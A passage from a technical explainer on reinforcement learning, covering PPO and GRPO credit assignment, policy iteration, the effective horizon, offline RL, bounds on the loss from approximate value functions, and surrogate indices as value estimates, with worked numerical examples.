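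Yet PPO does train models to reason, and the setting of λ explains how it can. Wang and colleagues set γ and λ to 1, so the credit for each token is the final outcome minus the critic's value at that point. Information about the future comes from the outcome, and the critic is only a baseline. Schulman and colleagues showed that a bad critic at λ = 1 adds noise but no bias. At λ = 0, the actor would depend on that same critic for all its information about the future and would learn very little.

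Wang and colleagues improved the critic by having it add up one number per token and convert the running total into a probability. Average scores on mathematics tests rose by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one. In a separate test with the policy held fixed, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same training objective. The new critic was still close to chance, and its small advantage may not explain all of the improvement in scores.

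Other methods don't use a critic. The best known is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so before any rescaling, every token in a correct answer gets a credit of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25, including the bad steps in correct answers and the good steps in wrong ones. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter sequences.

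GRPO treats the whole answer as one action, as Wang and colleagues note, which makes this a zero-discount problem. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If every token gets the same credit, the update is therefore that credit times the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which is the update for a bandit whose actions are complete answers. The same training run has γ = 1 if we count tokens as steps and γ = 0 if we count answers as steps. The zero discount ignores no later reward here, because the task ends with the answer. A method called SPPO explicitly treats reasoning as a contextual bandit over complete answers and learns a single value to compare them with.

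With several turns, what counts as a step matters, because an early turn affects what the model sees later. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of handling this. GRPO applied directly to whole episodes gives every turn the same credit, so a bad early search gets as much credit as the good steps after it. A common version of PPO copies the reward for the whole episode to the end of every turn, then computes credit within each turn separately. Each turn is then a one-step problem whose reward is the eventual outcome of the task. This is the zero-discount agent with Q^π as its reward, except that it uses a single observed outcome in place of Q^π. Turn-PPO instead learns a value for the situation at the start of each turn.

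Chen and colleagues train one critic to estimate values for both turns and tokens. The turn-level estimate sets the average credit for a turn, and the token-level estimate distributes credit among its tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their method solved 95.5% of simulated household tasks and 76.0% of simulated shopping tasks, more than the other methods they tested. A critic built from the first 2 of the 28 layers of a smaller pretrained model did better than a full-size critic and took about 90% less time to run and train. The reported spread reflects three samplings of each trained model but no repeated training, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance in training.

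They set γ and λ to 1 between tokens, so credit relies on the observed outcome, and to 0.95 between turns, so a TD error ten turns later counts for only about 36% of its size. The longer the delay, the more a turn's credit has to come from the critic's estimate of the state that turn led to.

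## Whose future does the estimate describe?

A value estimate fitted to records of past behaviour approximates Q^π, not Q*, where π is the policy that produced the records, such as a beginner's way of playing chess or last year's version of a recommender system. Acting greedily on Q^π does at least as well as following π, but generally falls short of the best policy.

Suppose the records in the three-state example come from a policy that, in A, takes the 2 half the time and goes on to B the other half. In B it always takes the 3, and in C it always quits. With γ = 0.9, C is worth 0 under this policy and B is worth 3. Going on from A is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so A is worth the average of 2 and 2.7, or 2.35.

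The first column of numbers below gives the value of taking each action once and then following the logged policy. Each later column gives the values of the policy that acts greedily on the previous column.

| State | Action | Q of the logged policy | Q after one round | Q after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | take 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | go on | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| B | take 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
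| B | go on | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | wait | 2.7 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| C | take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | quit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that acts greedily on the logged policy's values goes on from A, takes the 3 in B, and would take the 10 in C. This policy is worth 2.7 from A, a small gain over 2.35. The agent never reaches C, because going on from B scores 0. That score is correct for an agent that goes on once and then follows the logged policy, which quits in C. The first column doesn't reflect that the new agent would take the 10.

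Under the new policy, C is worth 10, so going on from B is worth 9, which is more than the 3. Acting greedily on this second set of values means going on twice and taking the 10, which is worth 8.1 from A. The values after two rounds are the Q* values from the first section, so a third round changes nothing.

A long-horizon agent would not need the second round. Suppose a designer shapes the rewards with the logged policy's state values as the potential (2.35 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C). The shaped reward is then 0.35 for going on from A, 0 for taking the 3 in B, −3 for going on from B, and 10 for taking the 10. An agent with γ = 0 goes on from A and takes the 3. An agent with γ = 0.9 goes on to the 10, because its return is 0.35 − 2.7 + 8.1 = 5.75 if it does and only 0.35 if it stops at B.

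### Why one round never makes the policy worse

The policy improvement theorem guarantees that acting greedily on a policy π's own action values does at least as well as following π. More generally, if the action that a policy π′ chooses in every state s has an action value under π of at least V^π(s), then π′ has at least the value of π in every state. Its value is strictly higher in any state where the chosen action's value is strictly greater than V^π(s).

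A greedy policy always meets the condition, because V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π might take, and the highest Q-value can't be below the average. The proof works like the one for Q*, by comparing agents that follow π′ for a while and then switch to π.

1. An agent follows π′ for one step and then switches to π. Its expected return is the Q^π of its first action, which is at least V^π(s) by assumption.
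2. An agent follows π′ for two steps and then switches. Its first action is the same as in step 1. From the next state on, it follows π′ for one more step, while the agent in step 1 follows π immediately. By step 1, the extra step of π′ can't lower the return from any state, so this agent does at least as well.
3. The same comparison shows that three steps of π′ are at least as good as two, four at least as good as three, and so on.
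4. As the number of steps grows, the return approaches that of an agent that follows π′ forever, because the remaining rewards carry less and less weight. The value of π′ is therefore at least the Q^π of its first action, which is at least V^π(s).

As with Q*, step 4 holds only if γ is below 1 or the episode is sure to end. Otherwise the greedy agent could wait in B forever and do worse than the logged policy.

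If a greedy round improves no state's value, then V^π(s) already equals the highest Q^π(s, a) in every state. This is the Bellman optimality equation, and for γ below 1 only V* solves it, so the policy was already optimal. Until then, each round raises the value of some state, and because values keep rising, no policy can repeat. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action per state, so repeated rounds must end at an optimal policy.

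This procedure is called policy iteration. Howard (1960) presented it, with a proof, in *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* as a cycle between a "value-determination operation" and a "policy-improvement routine". Bellman had already published on iteration in policy space by 1957. Howard (2002) recalled that he had not known of Bellman's ideas when he was writing his thesis that year, though his adviser might have. The same argument applies when the value estimates come from a human expert who approves or disapproves of each action. A later section covers this case.

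The number of rounds policy iteration needs depends on how many mistakes have to be corrected one after another, starting with the latest. If the immediate reward in A is 4 instead of 2, it needs three rounds. The first corrects the choice in C, the second corrects B, and the third corrects A, because going on from A is worth more than 4 only once B and C are corrected. The policy gradient got stuck in this variant because the agent never visited B. Policy iteration succeeds because it recomputes the values of every state, including those the agent doesn't reach.

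### How often one round is enough

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures how often a single greedy round finds the optimum when it starts from a policy that picks actions at random. The team collected 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from procedurally generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. A program listed every state and transition in each one, so the team could compute the random policy's action values exactly.

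Acting greedily on those values was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. The team also trained PPO on each environment for five million steps.

| Is greedy choice on the random policy's values optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 80 | 24 |
| no | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where one round was enough and in 29% of the others. In the 15 of those others where PPO succeeded, looking a few steps ahead using the random policy's values also found the optimum.

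The three-state example shows that a random policy can be a good starting point. It takes the 10 in C half the time, so C is worth 5 and going on from B is worth 4.5, more than the 3. B is worth about 3.6, so going on from A is worth about 3.2, more than the 2. One greedy round therefore gives the optimal policy. The logged policy needed two rounds because it always quits in C, so its values don't include the 10.

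The ranking of actions can be right and still be very hard to learn. Suppose one sequence of ten actions, with two options at each step, earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns nothing. The random policy's value for the correct first action is 1/512, and its value for the wrong one is 0. Choosing greedily is optimal, but an agent that estimates these values from random play usually needs hundreds of attempts to see the reward once.

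Laidlaw and colleagues account for this with a measure called the effective horizon, which they define through a simple algorithm. From the current state, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m episodes of random play. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return, then repeats the process at the next step. With A actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest k + log_A m that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, needing 81 random episodes per sequence adds as much to the effective horizon as looking four steps further ahead.

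The effective horizon can be short even when rewards are far away. If every good action earns 1, the effective horizon is close to 1 and barely grows with the length of the episode. It stays the same if the environment gives all the reward at the end, because random play reaches the end and still earns more on average after a better first action. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which implies about 180 million steps of experience, while the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN (a form of Q-learning with a neural network) both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

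Across the environments that PPO solved, the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed. The number of steps DQN needed had a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's, and other theoretical measures had correlations between 0.24 and 0.69.

People built these benchmarks for learning algorithms, and the team shortened some of them to keep the number of states manageable. One round could solve a quite different share of problems that weren't designed for learning. The paper also constructs a bad case, in which one action gives a reward of 0.75 immediately and one long sequence, starting with a different action, gives a reward of 1 at the end. With two actions and ten steps, the two first actions have values of 0.75 and 1/512 under the random policy, so the agent takes the 0.75. Each extra step of lookahead doubles the smaller value, but it exceeds 0.75 only once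 the lookahead covers the whole episode.

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, made the same 155 environments stochastic by giving each step a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. They used a looser standard, counting an environment as solved if the agent covered at least 95% of the gap between the lowest possible return and the best one. A single round of acting greedily on the random policy's values solved more than half of the environments, and many more needed only one to four extra steps of lookahead. They also built a learning algorithm on this principle, using neural networks to estimate the values. It found an optimal policy in 85% of the cases where PPO and DQN both did, and in none of the cases where both failed.

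*Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) points out that starting from random play has an advantage, because its values are much easier to estimate than V*. Estimating them doesn't require finding a good policy first.

### One step from a fixed log

Often the learner can't collect new experience, for example because trying out new behaviour would be dangerous or expensive. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed set of records instead. The learner then can't compute the whole table of values. The logged policy in the three-state example never goes on from B, so its records cover only three of the seven actions: both actions in A and taking the 3 in B. A model fitted to these records can score the other four actions, but those scores are guesses.

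Repeated rounds can magnify the errors in such guesses. Suppose the model is accurate except that it gives waiting in B an immediate reward of 0.4 when the true reward is 0. Under the logged policy, waiting then scores 3.1 instead of 2.7. This is higher than the alternative's 3, so the greedy policy waits. If the learner re-evaluates this new policy with the same records, it counts the false reward at every step and scores waiting at 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. The true value of waiting is now 0, so the error has grown from 0.4 to 4. An agent that could act would wait a few times, get nothing and correct its estimate.

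Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, call this iterative error exploitation. They compared three ways of learning from a log, each with a penalty for straying from the logged behaviour:

- The one-step method fits the logged policy's action values, improves the policy once against them, and stops.
- The multi-step method evaluates the new policy, improves it again, and repeats this for several complete rounds.
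- The iterative method alternates between tiny updates of the values and tiny updates of the policy, as most earlier offline methods do.

The one-step method needs values only for the behaviour that produced the data. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method never has to evaluate a policy on actions outside that data.

The tests used simulated robots from D4RL, a standard benchmark where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows the paper's results averaged over three robots.

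| Source of the data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| partly trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| random policy | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

The iterative method here lacked some refinements that other teams had added. The best of three one-step variants beat the best published iterative scores on 10 of 16 datasets, tied on one and lost on five, including all three with random data. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results favors the one-step side, though the published scores were also the best of several. Every method could try six settings in the simulator, which is impossible with only logged data.

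Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the iterative method often began to learn and then collapsed. It overestimated the value of the policy it had reached, while fresh models trained on separate data did not show the same overestimation. This supports their explanation that the policy had learned to favor actions whose values were overestimated. A stronger penalty for departing from the logged policy prevented the collapse, but it also kept the learned policy so close to the logged one that all three methods scored about the same.

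Extra rounds help when the data cover many different actions and the logged policy is poor. Broad coverage makes the errors smaller, and a poor policy's values are little guide to where good behaviour leads. In an experiment that mixed random data with data from the partly trained policy, the one-step method overtook the iterative one after surprisingly little of the better data was added.

This seems to conflict with the results of Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that one round of improvement from random play often gives an optimal policy. Differences between the settings could explain the conflict. Laidlaw and colleagues computed exact values, and their algorithm collects fresh random play from each new state that its improved policy reaches. The offline learner has only a fixed sample, mostly from states that a randomly moving robot reaches, and the penalty keeps it close to random behaviour.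 The robots also choose from a continuous range of movements instead of a short list of actions.

### Getting more than one step out of a log

Some methods try to estimate optimal values using only actions that appear in the data. *Implicit Q-learning*, which *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) contrasts with the one-step method, does this by approximating the Bellman optimality equation. In the three-state example it can't find the 10, because no logged episode takes it. But suppose the log also contained one episode that started in B, went on to C and quit, and another that started in C and took the 10. No single episode would go from A to the 10, but combining the episodes would give the route a value of 8.1.

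*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) distinguishes behaviour value from optimal value for agents that must reach a given goal. The value of a state is γ raised to the number of steps to the goal. If a logged route took 40 steps and the shortest takes 25, then at γ = 0.99 the behaviour value is about 0.67 and the optimal value about 0.78.

Their method, DCRL, learns both with one network. It repeatedly halves each logged route down to single steps and learns the short pieces before the longer ones. The value of a route is the product of the values of its two halves, so the method never has to choose among noisy estimates. A route of 1,024 steps needs 10 levels of halving, while one-step TD has to pass information through about 1,000 updates. This part learns how long the logged routes took. A separate training objective connects pieces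 of different routes and favours higher estimates, which moves the values towards the optimum.

On ten standard tasks, DCRL succeeded 68% of the time. Its success rate fell to 39% without the recursive cutting and to 45% without the objective that connects routes. The 45% doesn't isolate the effect of using behaviour values alone, because that variant appears to use a more optimistic form of the remaining objective. On five especially long tasks, DCRL averaged 64%, against 55% for the best earlier method, which splits tasks into subgoals. The earlier method did better on the two tasks that involve moving several cubes, succeeding 74% of the time against DCRL's 37% on one and 15% against 5% on the other.

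Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, tested whether to improve a policy in one large step or several small ones. Their baseline, TD3+BC, trains a policy to score well on a critic while staying close to the logged actions. They replaced this single policy with a chain of four. The first stays close to the logged actions, and each later one stays close to the policy before it. The critic's targets come only from the first policy, so its values describe that policy's future even though the agent acts with the last. The chain is therefore not equivalent to four rounds of policy iteration.

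They varied how strongly the training favoured the critic's scores over staying close to the data. On nine D4RL tasks, the average scores were:

| Weight on the critic's scores | One policy | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| low | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| medium | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| high | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The chain mainly made training less sensitive to a badly chosen weight. Choi and colleagues drew the boundaries between the three ranges after seeing the results. When they tried the idea with other kinds of policy, extra steps helped on some tasks and failed on others. In a control experiment, tying the later policies to the first one instead of to their immediate predecessors worked about as well on average, so the gain can't come only from moving the reference point along the chain. Part of it may come from the first policy, which stays closer to the logged actions than the baseline does, so the critic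 has to evaluate fewer actions that the log doesn't cover.

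## How much is lost when the estimate is wrong?

The guarantees for greedy choice assume exact values, but a learned estimate is never exact. When researchers began replacing tables of values with neural networks, it was unclear whether a small error could ruin an agent's behaviour. *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) showed that the resulting loss in performance is bounded.

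Suppose a value estimate is within ε (epsilon) of V* in every state. An agent that acts greedily on it then loses at most

2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy, from any starting state. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 18 times the error, and at γ = 0.99 it is 198 times. Bertsekas had published a slightly looser version in 1987.

### Where the bound comes from

Reward shaping with V* as the potential gives a short derivation of the loss. The potentials telescope, so a policy's total loss is exactly the discounted sum of how far each action along its path falls short of the best one.

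1. Suppose the greedy agent picks action b in a state where action a is best. On the estimates, b must score at least as high as a.
2. Each score is the immediate reward plus γ times an estimate that is off by at most ε. Replacing the estimates with the true values therefore moves each score by at most γε, so b's true action value is at most 2γε below a's.
3. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step. The discounted sum is 2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals 2γε/(1 − γ).

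Singh and Yee likewise interpret the result to mean that the agent does no worse than one that loses about twice the approximation error at every step. If the designer instead rewards the agent with an estimate of Q*, the bound on the loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), because the error is not discounted before the agent compares actions. Errors of up to α in the immediate rewards add 2α/(1 − γ) to the bound.

Trained agents don't always pick the top-scoring action. According to the lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss*, choosing actions that score up to η below the top adds another η/(1 − γ) to the bound on the loss.

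### A problem that reaches the bound

In state X, one action ends the task with a reward of 0. The other costs 1.8 and leaves the agent in X. The best policy ends the task at once, so the true values of X and of the end are both 0. Now suppose the estimate is +1 for X and −1 for the end, so that ε = 1. With γ = 0.9, the scores are:

- ending the task: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9
- staying in X: −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9

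The actions tie, so a greedy agent may stay. Staying changes nothing, so the agent may stay at every later step too. It then loses 1.8 per step, for a discounted total of 18, which equals the bound.

This happens only when the two errors have opposite signs. If the designer fixes the value of the end at 0, as is usual, an error of +1 for X can offset a penalty of at most 0.9 per step, so the total loss is at most 9.

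The three-state example also reaches the bound. Suppose the estimate is 9.5 for both B and C, whose true values are 9 and 10. Moving from B to C and waiting in B then both score 8.55. An agent that breaks the tie by waiting never collects the 10, so it loses 9, which equals the bound of 18 × 0.5 for an error of 0.5.

*Upper bounds on policy loss* calls the bound quite likely loose. These examples show that no better bound holds for every problem, but in most problems the actual loss will be much smaller, and the bound is often too weak to be useful. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is below 100 only if ε is below about 0.5, which means the estimate has to be accurate to within about half a point on that scale.

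Nobody can measure ε without knowing V*, but Singh and Yee give a limit on ε that designers can compute. If one Bellman update changes the estimate by at most δ (delta) in any state, ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, this adds another factor of 10 to the limit on the loss. With the estimates of 9.5, the update lowers B to 8.55, a change of 0.95, so the computed limit on ε is 9.5, while the true error is 0.5. The resulting limit on the loss is 171, although no policy in this problem can lose more than 10.

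### When errors do no harm

Adding the same constant to every state's estimate changes nothing. The lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound* use this fact in their proof of the bound: if every estimate rises by c, every one-step score rises by γc, and the order of the actions stays the same. What matters is therefore the spread between the most overestimated and the most underestimated state, and ε in the bound can be half that spread. (TD-Gammon's errors largely canceled for this reason.)

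In a task that ends, the constant has to apply to the final state too, or the agent may finish too late or too early.

Errors also do no harm when 2γε is smaller than the gap between the best action and the second best, because the greedy choice is then still correct (step 2 of the derivation). At A in the three-state example, the gap is 6.1, so any error below about 3.4 is safe. At B, the gap between going on and waiting is only 0.9, so the error has to stay below 0.5. The loss in this example is zero for any error below 0.5 and can jump to 9 once the error reaches 0.5.

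The gap also determines how much data an agent needs. Cooke and colleagues use a bound on the effective horizon in which the number of random episodes grows with one over the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of episodes. Shaping doesn't help with this because it leaves the gaps unchanged.

An error matters only in states that the agent can reach within one step of its path. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, study tasks, such as guiding a robot to a goal, that have no discount and end when the agent reaches a final state. Here too the loss is exactly the expected sum of the shortfalls along the agent's path, so an error counts again on every visit. If the estimate is off by at most ε in every state, the loss is at most 2ε times the expected number of steps the agent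 takes to finish.

The number of steps the agent takes depends on its own policy, and a bad estimate can make it infinite. Hansson and Wahlberg prove that an agent minimizing the number of steps to its goal will arrive if the error ε in its estimated distance is below half a step, and that this threshold cannot be raised. If the estimate is half a step too short for the agent's present state and half a step too long for the next state on the route, staying put looks as good as moving. For errors below the threshold, their bound implies that the agent takes at most 1/(1 − 2ε) times as long as the best policy, so an error of a quarter of a step can at most double the trip.

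Discounted bounds can hide this kind of failure. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward doesn't necessarily mean the agent nearly succeeded. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives 50 steps from now is worth about 0.05 today, so an agent that never reaches it loses only that much.

### Looking further ahead

An agent can rely less on its estimate by planning several steps with the actual rewards and using the estimate only for what comes after them. Suppose the estimates are 9.6 for B and 9.4 for C. An agent in B that looks one step ahead scores waiting at 8.64 and going on to C at 8.46, so it waits. If it looks two steps ahead, it finds the reward of 10, which is worth 9 after discounting. No plan that relies on the estimates scores above 7.8, so it goes on to C.

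Sun and colleagues prove that if the agent makes the best plan for k steps and then uses the estimate, the loss is at most 2γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ), because the error enters only once every k steps, with a weight of γᵏ. This bound assumes that one policy is the best k-step plan from every state at once, which holds if the agent carries out each plan in full before making the next. If the agent makes a new plan after every step, the Singh and Yee argument gives a bound of 2γᵏε/(1 − γ) instead, because exact planning over k − 1 steps shrinks the error by a factor of γᵏ⁻¹ before the greedy choice. The table shows both bounds at γ = 0.9, as multiples of ε.

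| Steps of lookahead (k) | Carries out each plan in full | Makes a new plan at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

(Sun and colleagues state their theorem without the factor of 2, which gives 9, 1.4 and 0.54 for k = 1, 5 and 10.)

They also prove that the bound for greedy one-step choice, 18 times the error at γ = 0.9, can't be improved in general. Their example has two rows of states, and the agent can move to either row at any time. Each step in the bottom row costs 1, and each step in the top row costs nothing. The true future costs are 0 for the top and 1 for the bottom, but the estimate is slightly above 0.5 for the top and slightly below 0.5 for the bottom. A one-step agent therefore moves to the bottom row every time, for a total discounted cost of 9, about 18 times the error of roughly 0.5.

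With two steps of lookahead, the best plan in this example is to stay on top for one step and then drop to the bottom, where the estimate is lower. An agent that carries out the whole plan is penalized on every second step and loses about 4.3. An agent that replans after every step never reaches the second half of its plan, so it stays on top and loses nothing, even though its guarantee is weaker. The table therefore ranks only worst cases. For the same reason, Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they write that k above 1 beats the one-step policy by at least the difference between the two coefficients. That is true of the worst problem for one-step choice, but in many problems one-step choice is already optimal.

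In their experiments, they fitted a value estimate to demonstrations by a trained agent, used it to shape the rewards, and trained new agents over a horizon of k steps, with 25 runs per setting. In simulated robot tasks with continuous movements, where the demonstrations covered few of the possible states, agents with k = 1 learned very little. Agents needed a k of about 20 to 30% of the full task length to perform well.

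Some estimates cause a one-step agent unlimited loss. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simple example in which the agent must steer a drifting quantity back to zero, and a single number K describes the estimated future cost. One-step choice keeps the system stable for any K above a threshold, but below it the quantity grows without limit. In such a problem, overestimating future costs is much safer than underestimating them. Looking further ahead generally widens the range of estimates that keep the system stable.

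Lookahead can introduce errors of its own, because the agent needs a model to plan with and has to search through more plans. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound with three terms. One is the value error multiplied by γᵏ, as in the result of Sun and colleagues, and the other two account for errors in the learned model and imperfect planning. An agent with a poor model may therefore do better by looking less far ahead.

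A designer who has no model can instead raise the discount factor that the agent applies to its shaped rewards. Sun and colleagues report a theorem from Ng's 2003 dissertation showing that, after shaping with a potential close to V*, a designer can lower the discount factor without losing much. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) similarly adds part of a value estimate to each reward and lowers the discount factor to match. This leads to the same policies as shaping with the estimate and then lowering the discount factor.

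Suppose the agent discounts the shaped rewards by a factor γ′ between 0 and γ. At each step it then uses the estimate for a share 1 − γ′/γ of the future and actual later rewards for the rest, and an argument like the earlier one limits the loss to 2(γ − γ′)ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this limit is 18ε for a zero-discount agent, 9ε at γ′ = 0.45, 2ε at γ′ = 0.8, and zero at γ′ = 0.9, where the shaping theorem applies. With the estimates of 9.6 and 9.4, the agent in B stops waiting once γ′ passes roughly 0.11. A little foresight can therefore be enough to correct a small error, provided that the designer rewards the agent for the change in value and not for the value itself.

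A method from control engineering still chooses actions one step at a time, but its errors add up differently. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) notes that, without a discount, greedy one-step choice can accumulate a loss of 2Nε over N steps. Its own controller has to satisfy a constraint on the learned estimate at each step. Summing these constraints along the path cancels the intermediate estimates, as potentials cancel in shaping, and leaves only the errors at the two ends. However, the controller may relax the constraint when necessary, and the total relaxation isn't bounded in advance, so the paper doesn't claim that either method is better in general.

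### Why a maximizer finds the errors

The bound depends on the largest error anywhere. A few large errors can matter even when most are small, because an agent that picks the highest score tends to pick actions whose scores are too high.

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is off by independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is about 1.5 too high on average. The highest is about 0.6 too high with two actions and about 2.5 too high with a hundred.

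Researchers had identified this problem in Q-learning by 1993. The Q-learning target uses the highest estimate for the next state, so every update copies the next state's overestimate into the current state's estimate. If every state has ten equally good actions and the noise never averages out, the overestimate grows until it reaches 0.9 × 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 14.

An overestimate that is the same in every state does no harm. In practice it varies, because some states have more actions or noisier estimates than others. In the example with unit noise, a state with ten actions looks about 1 point better than an equally good state with two, so the agent favors states with more actions.

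It also matters whether the noise stays the same. Suppose the scores for going on and waiting in B, truly 9 and 8.1, each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Waiting then ranks first about 26% of the time. If the agent draws new noise at each visit, it waits now and then but soon goes on, and loses about 0.3 on average. If the noise is a fixed error in a trained network, an agent that waits once waits forever, and the average loss is about 2.4. (A noisy overseer raises the same question, which a later section covers.)

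Double Q-learning, introduced in 2010, reduces the bias by keeping two estimates that learn from different experience. One picks the action and the other scores it. In the ten-action example, the second estimate's errors are independent of the choice, so the score is right on average. When the actions' true values differ, the method tends to underestimate slightly, because the first estimate doesn't always pick the best action. Later methods such as TD3 train two critics and use the lower of their scores in the target.

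### Actions the data doesn't cover

More data averages out random noise, but it doesn't help with actions that the data never contains. As the previous section showed, a model fitted to the logged policy's records can only guess what waiting in B is worth. Tests on held-out records can't catch a bad guess, because those records don't contain the missing actions either.

Training makes this worse by minimizing the average error over the recorded states. A network that is exactly right in 9,998 of 10,000 states and off by 1 in the other two has a tiny average error. If those two states are X and the end of the task, the agent can still lose 18. And the designer can't know in advance which errors will matter, because the new policy decides which states the agent visits. (Predictors can also go wrong because the records lack a variable that matters, which the next section covers.)

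The policy improvement theorem assumes exact values. If the value estimates are off by up to ε in every round, policy iteration guarantees only that the loss eventually settles below 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 180ε at γ = 0.9. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) reports that this bound can't be improved for policy iteration or for related methods that alternate greedy steps with partial evaluation. A better guarantee requires a different algorithm, and the paper's version keeps several recent policies and has the agent cycle through them.

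When the agent can't collect new data, the usual remedy is pessimism, which means scoring an action low unless the data supports a high score. Suppose no estimate is above the true Q*. If the agent picks b over the best action a, then b's true value is at least its score, which is at least a's score. The shortfall is therefore at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues a. Errors on other actions, even large errors on untried ones, don't affect this bound as long as they are underestimates.

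How well pessimism works depends on how well the data covers good behaviour. In the three-state example, the records don't show what happens after continuing from B, so a pessimistic agent takes the 3 and loses 6. The same trade-off applies to the offline methods in the previous section when they penalize departures from the logged actions. The chain of policies that Choi, Cho and Hong tested in 2026 reduces the loss from a badly chosen penalty.

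## When does a predictor of long-term outcomes act as a value function?

Economists, doctors and companies often must choose an action years before its results arrive. A school board sets class sizes now but cares about what the pupils will earn as adults. Doctors testing a cancer drug may look at tumor size because waiting to see who survives takes too long. In such cases it can help to use an outcome predictor, a model fitted to past data that predicts a long-term outcome from what people can observe soon after an action. A designer can then give the prediction to a zero-discount agent as its reward.

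### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of a long-term outcome. It uses data from an experiment, which records the action each person received and the early measurements, but not the long-term outcome. It also uses historical data, which include early measurements and long-term outcomes, but not actions.

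The surrogate index is a person's expected long-term outcome given their early measurements and background, estimated from historical data. To study how class size affects graduation, a researcher could use old school records to fit a formula that predicts graduation from maths and reading scores, then apply it to the pupils in a class-size experiment. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point adds 0.5 percentage points to the predicted chance of graduating and each reading point adds 1, the predicted effect is 4 percentage points.

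The method gives the right average effect under three conditions, each of which has a counterpart in reinforcement learning.

| Condition | What it requires | Counterpart in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same background, who receives which action doesn't depend on how they would have fared. Random assignment ensures this. | Past actions depended only on the state and on chance. |
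| Surrogacy | The action affects the long-term outcome only through the early measurements. | The early measurements and the background together form the next state. |
| Comparability | People with the same early measurements and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both sets of data. | The environment and the later policy have not changed. |

Surrogacy, a condition the statistician Ross Prentice proposed for clinical trials in 1989, is slightly weaker than requiring a full state. It requires only that knowing the action would not improve predictions, so the rest of the past may still improve them.

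Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, note that surrogacy resembles the assumption that a state is complete, and they compare the surrogate index to a fitted value function. They see the main difference as the level of detail. Reinforcement learning usually feeds a large description of the state to a neural network, while a surrogate index uses a few hand-picked measurements.

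### Why the index is a value estimate

The three conditions turn the average index into an action value in three steps.

1. Take the people in the experiment who received action a and then had early measurements s. By surrogacy, their average long-term outcome equals that of people with the same s and background who received a different action.
2. By comparability, it also equals the average outcome of such people in the historical data, which is the index at s.
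3. The average index among everyone who received a is therefore their average long-term outcome. Since chance decided who received a, this is also what a would achieve on average for other people with the same background.

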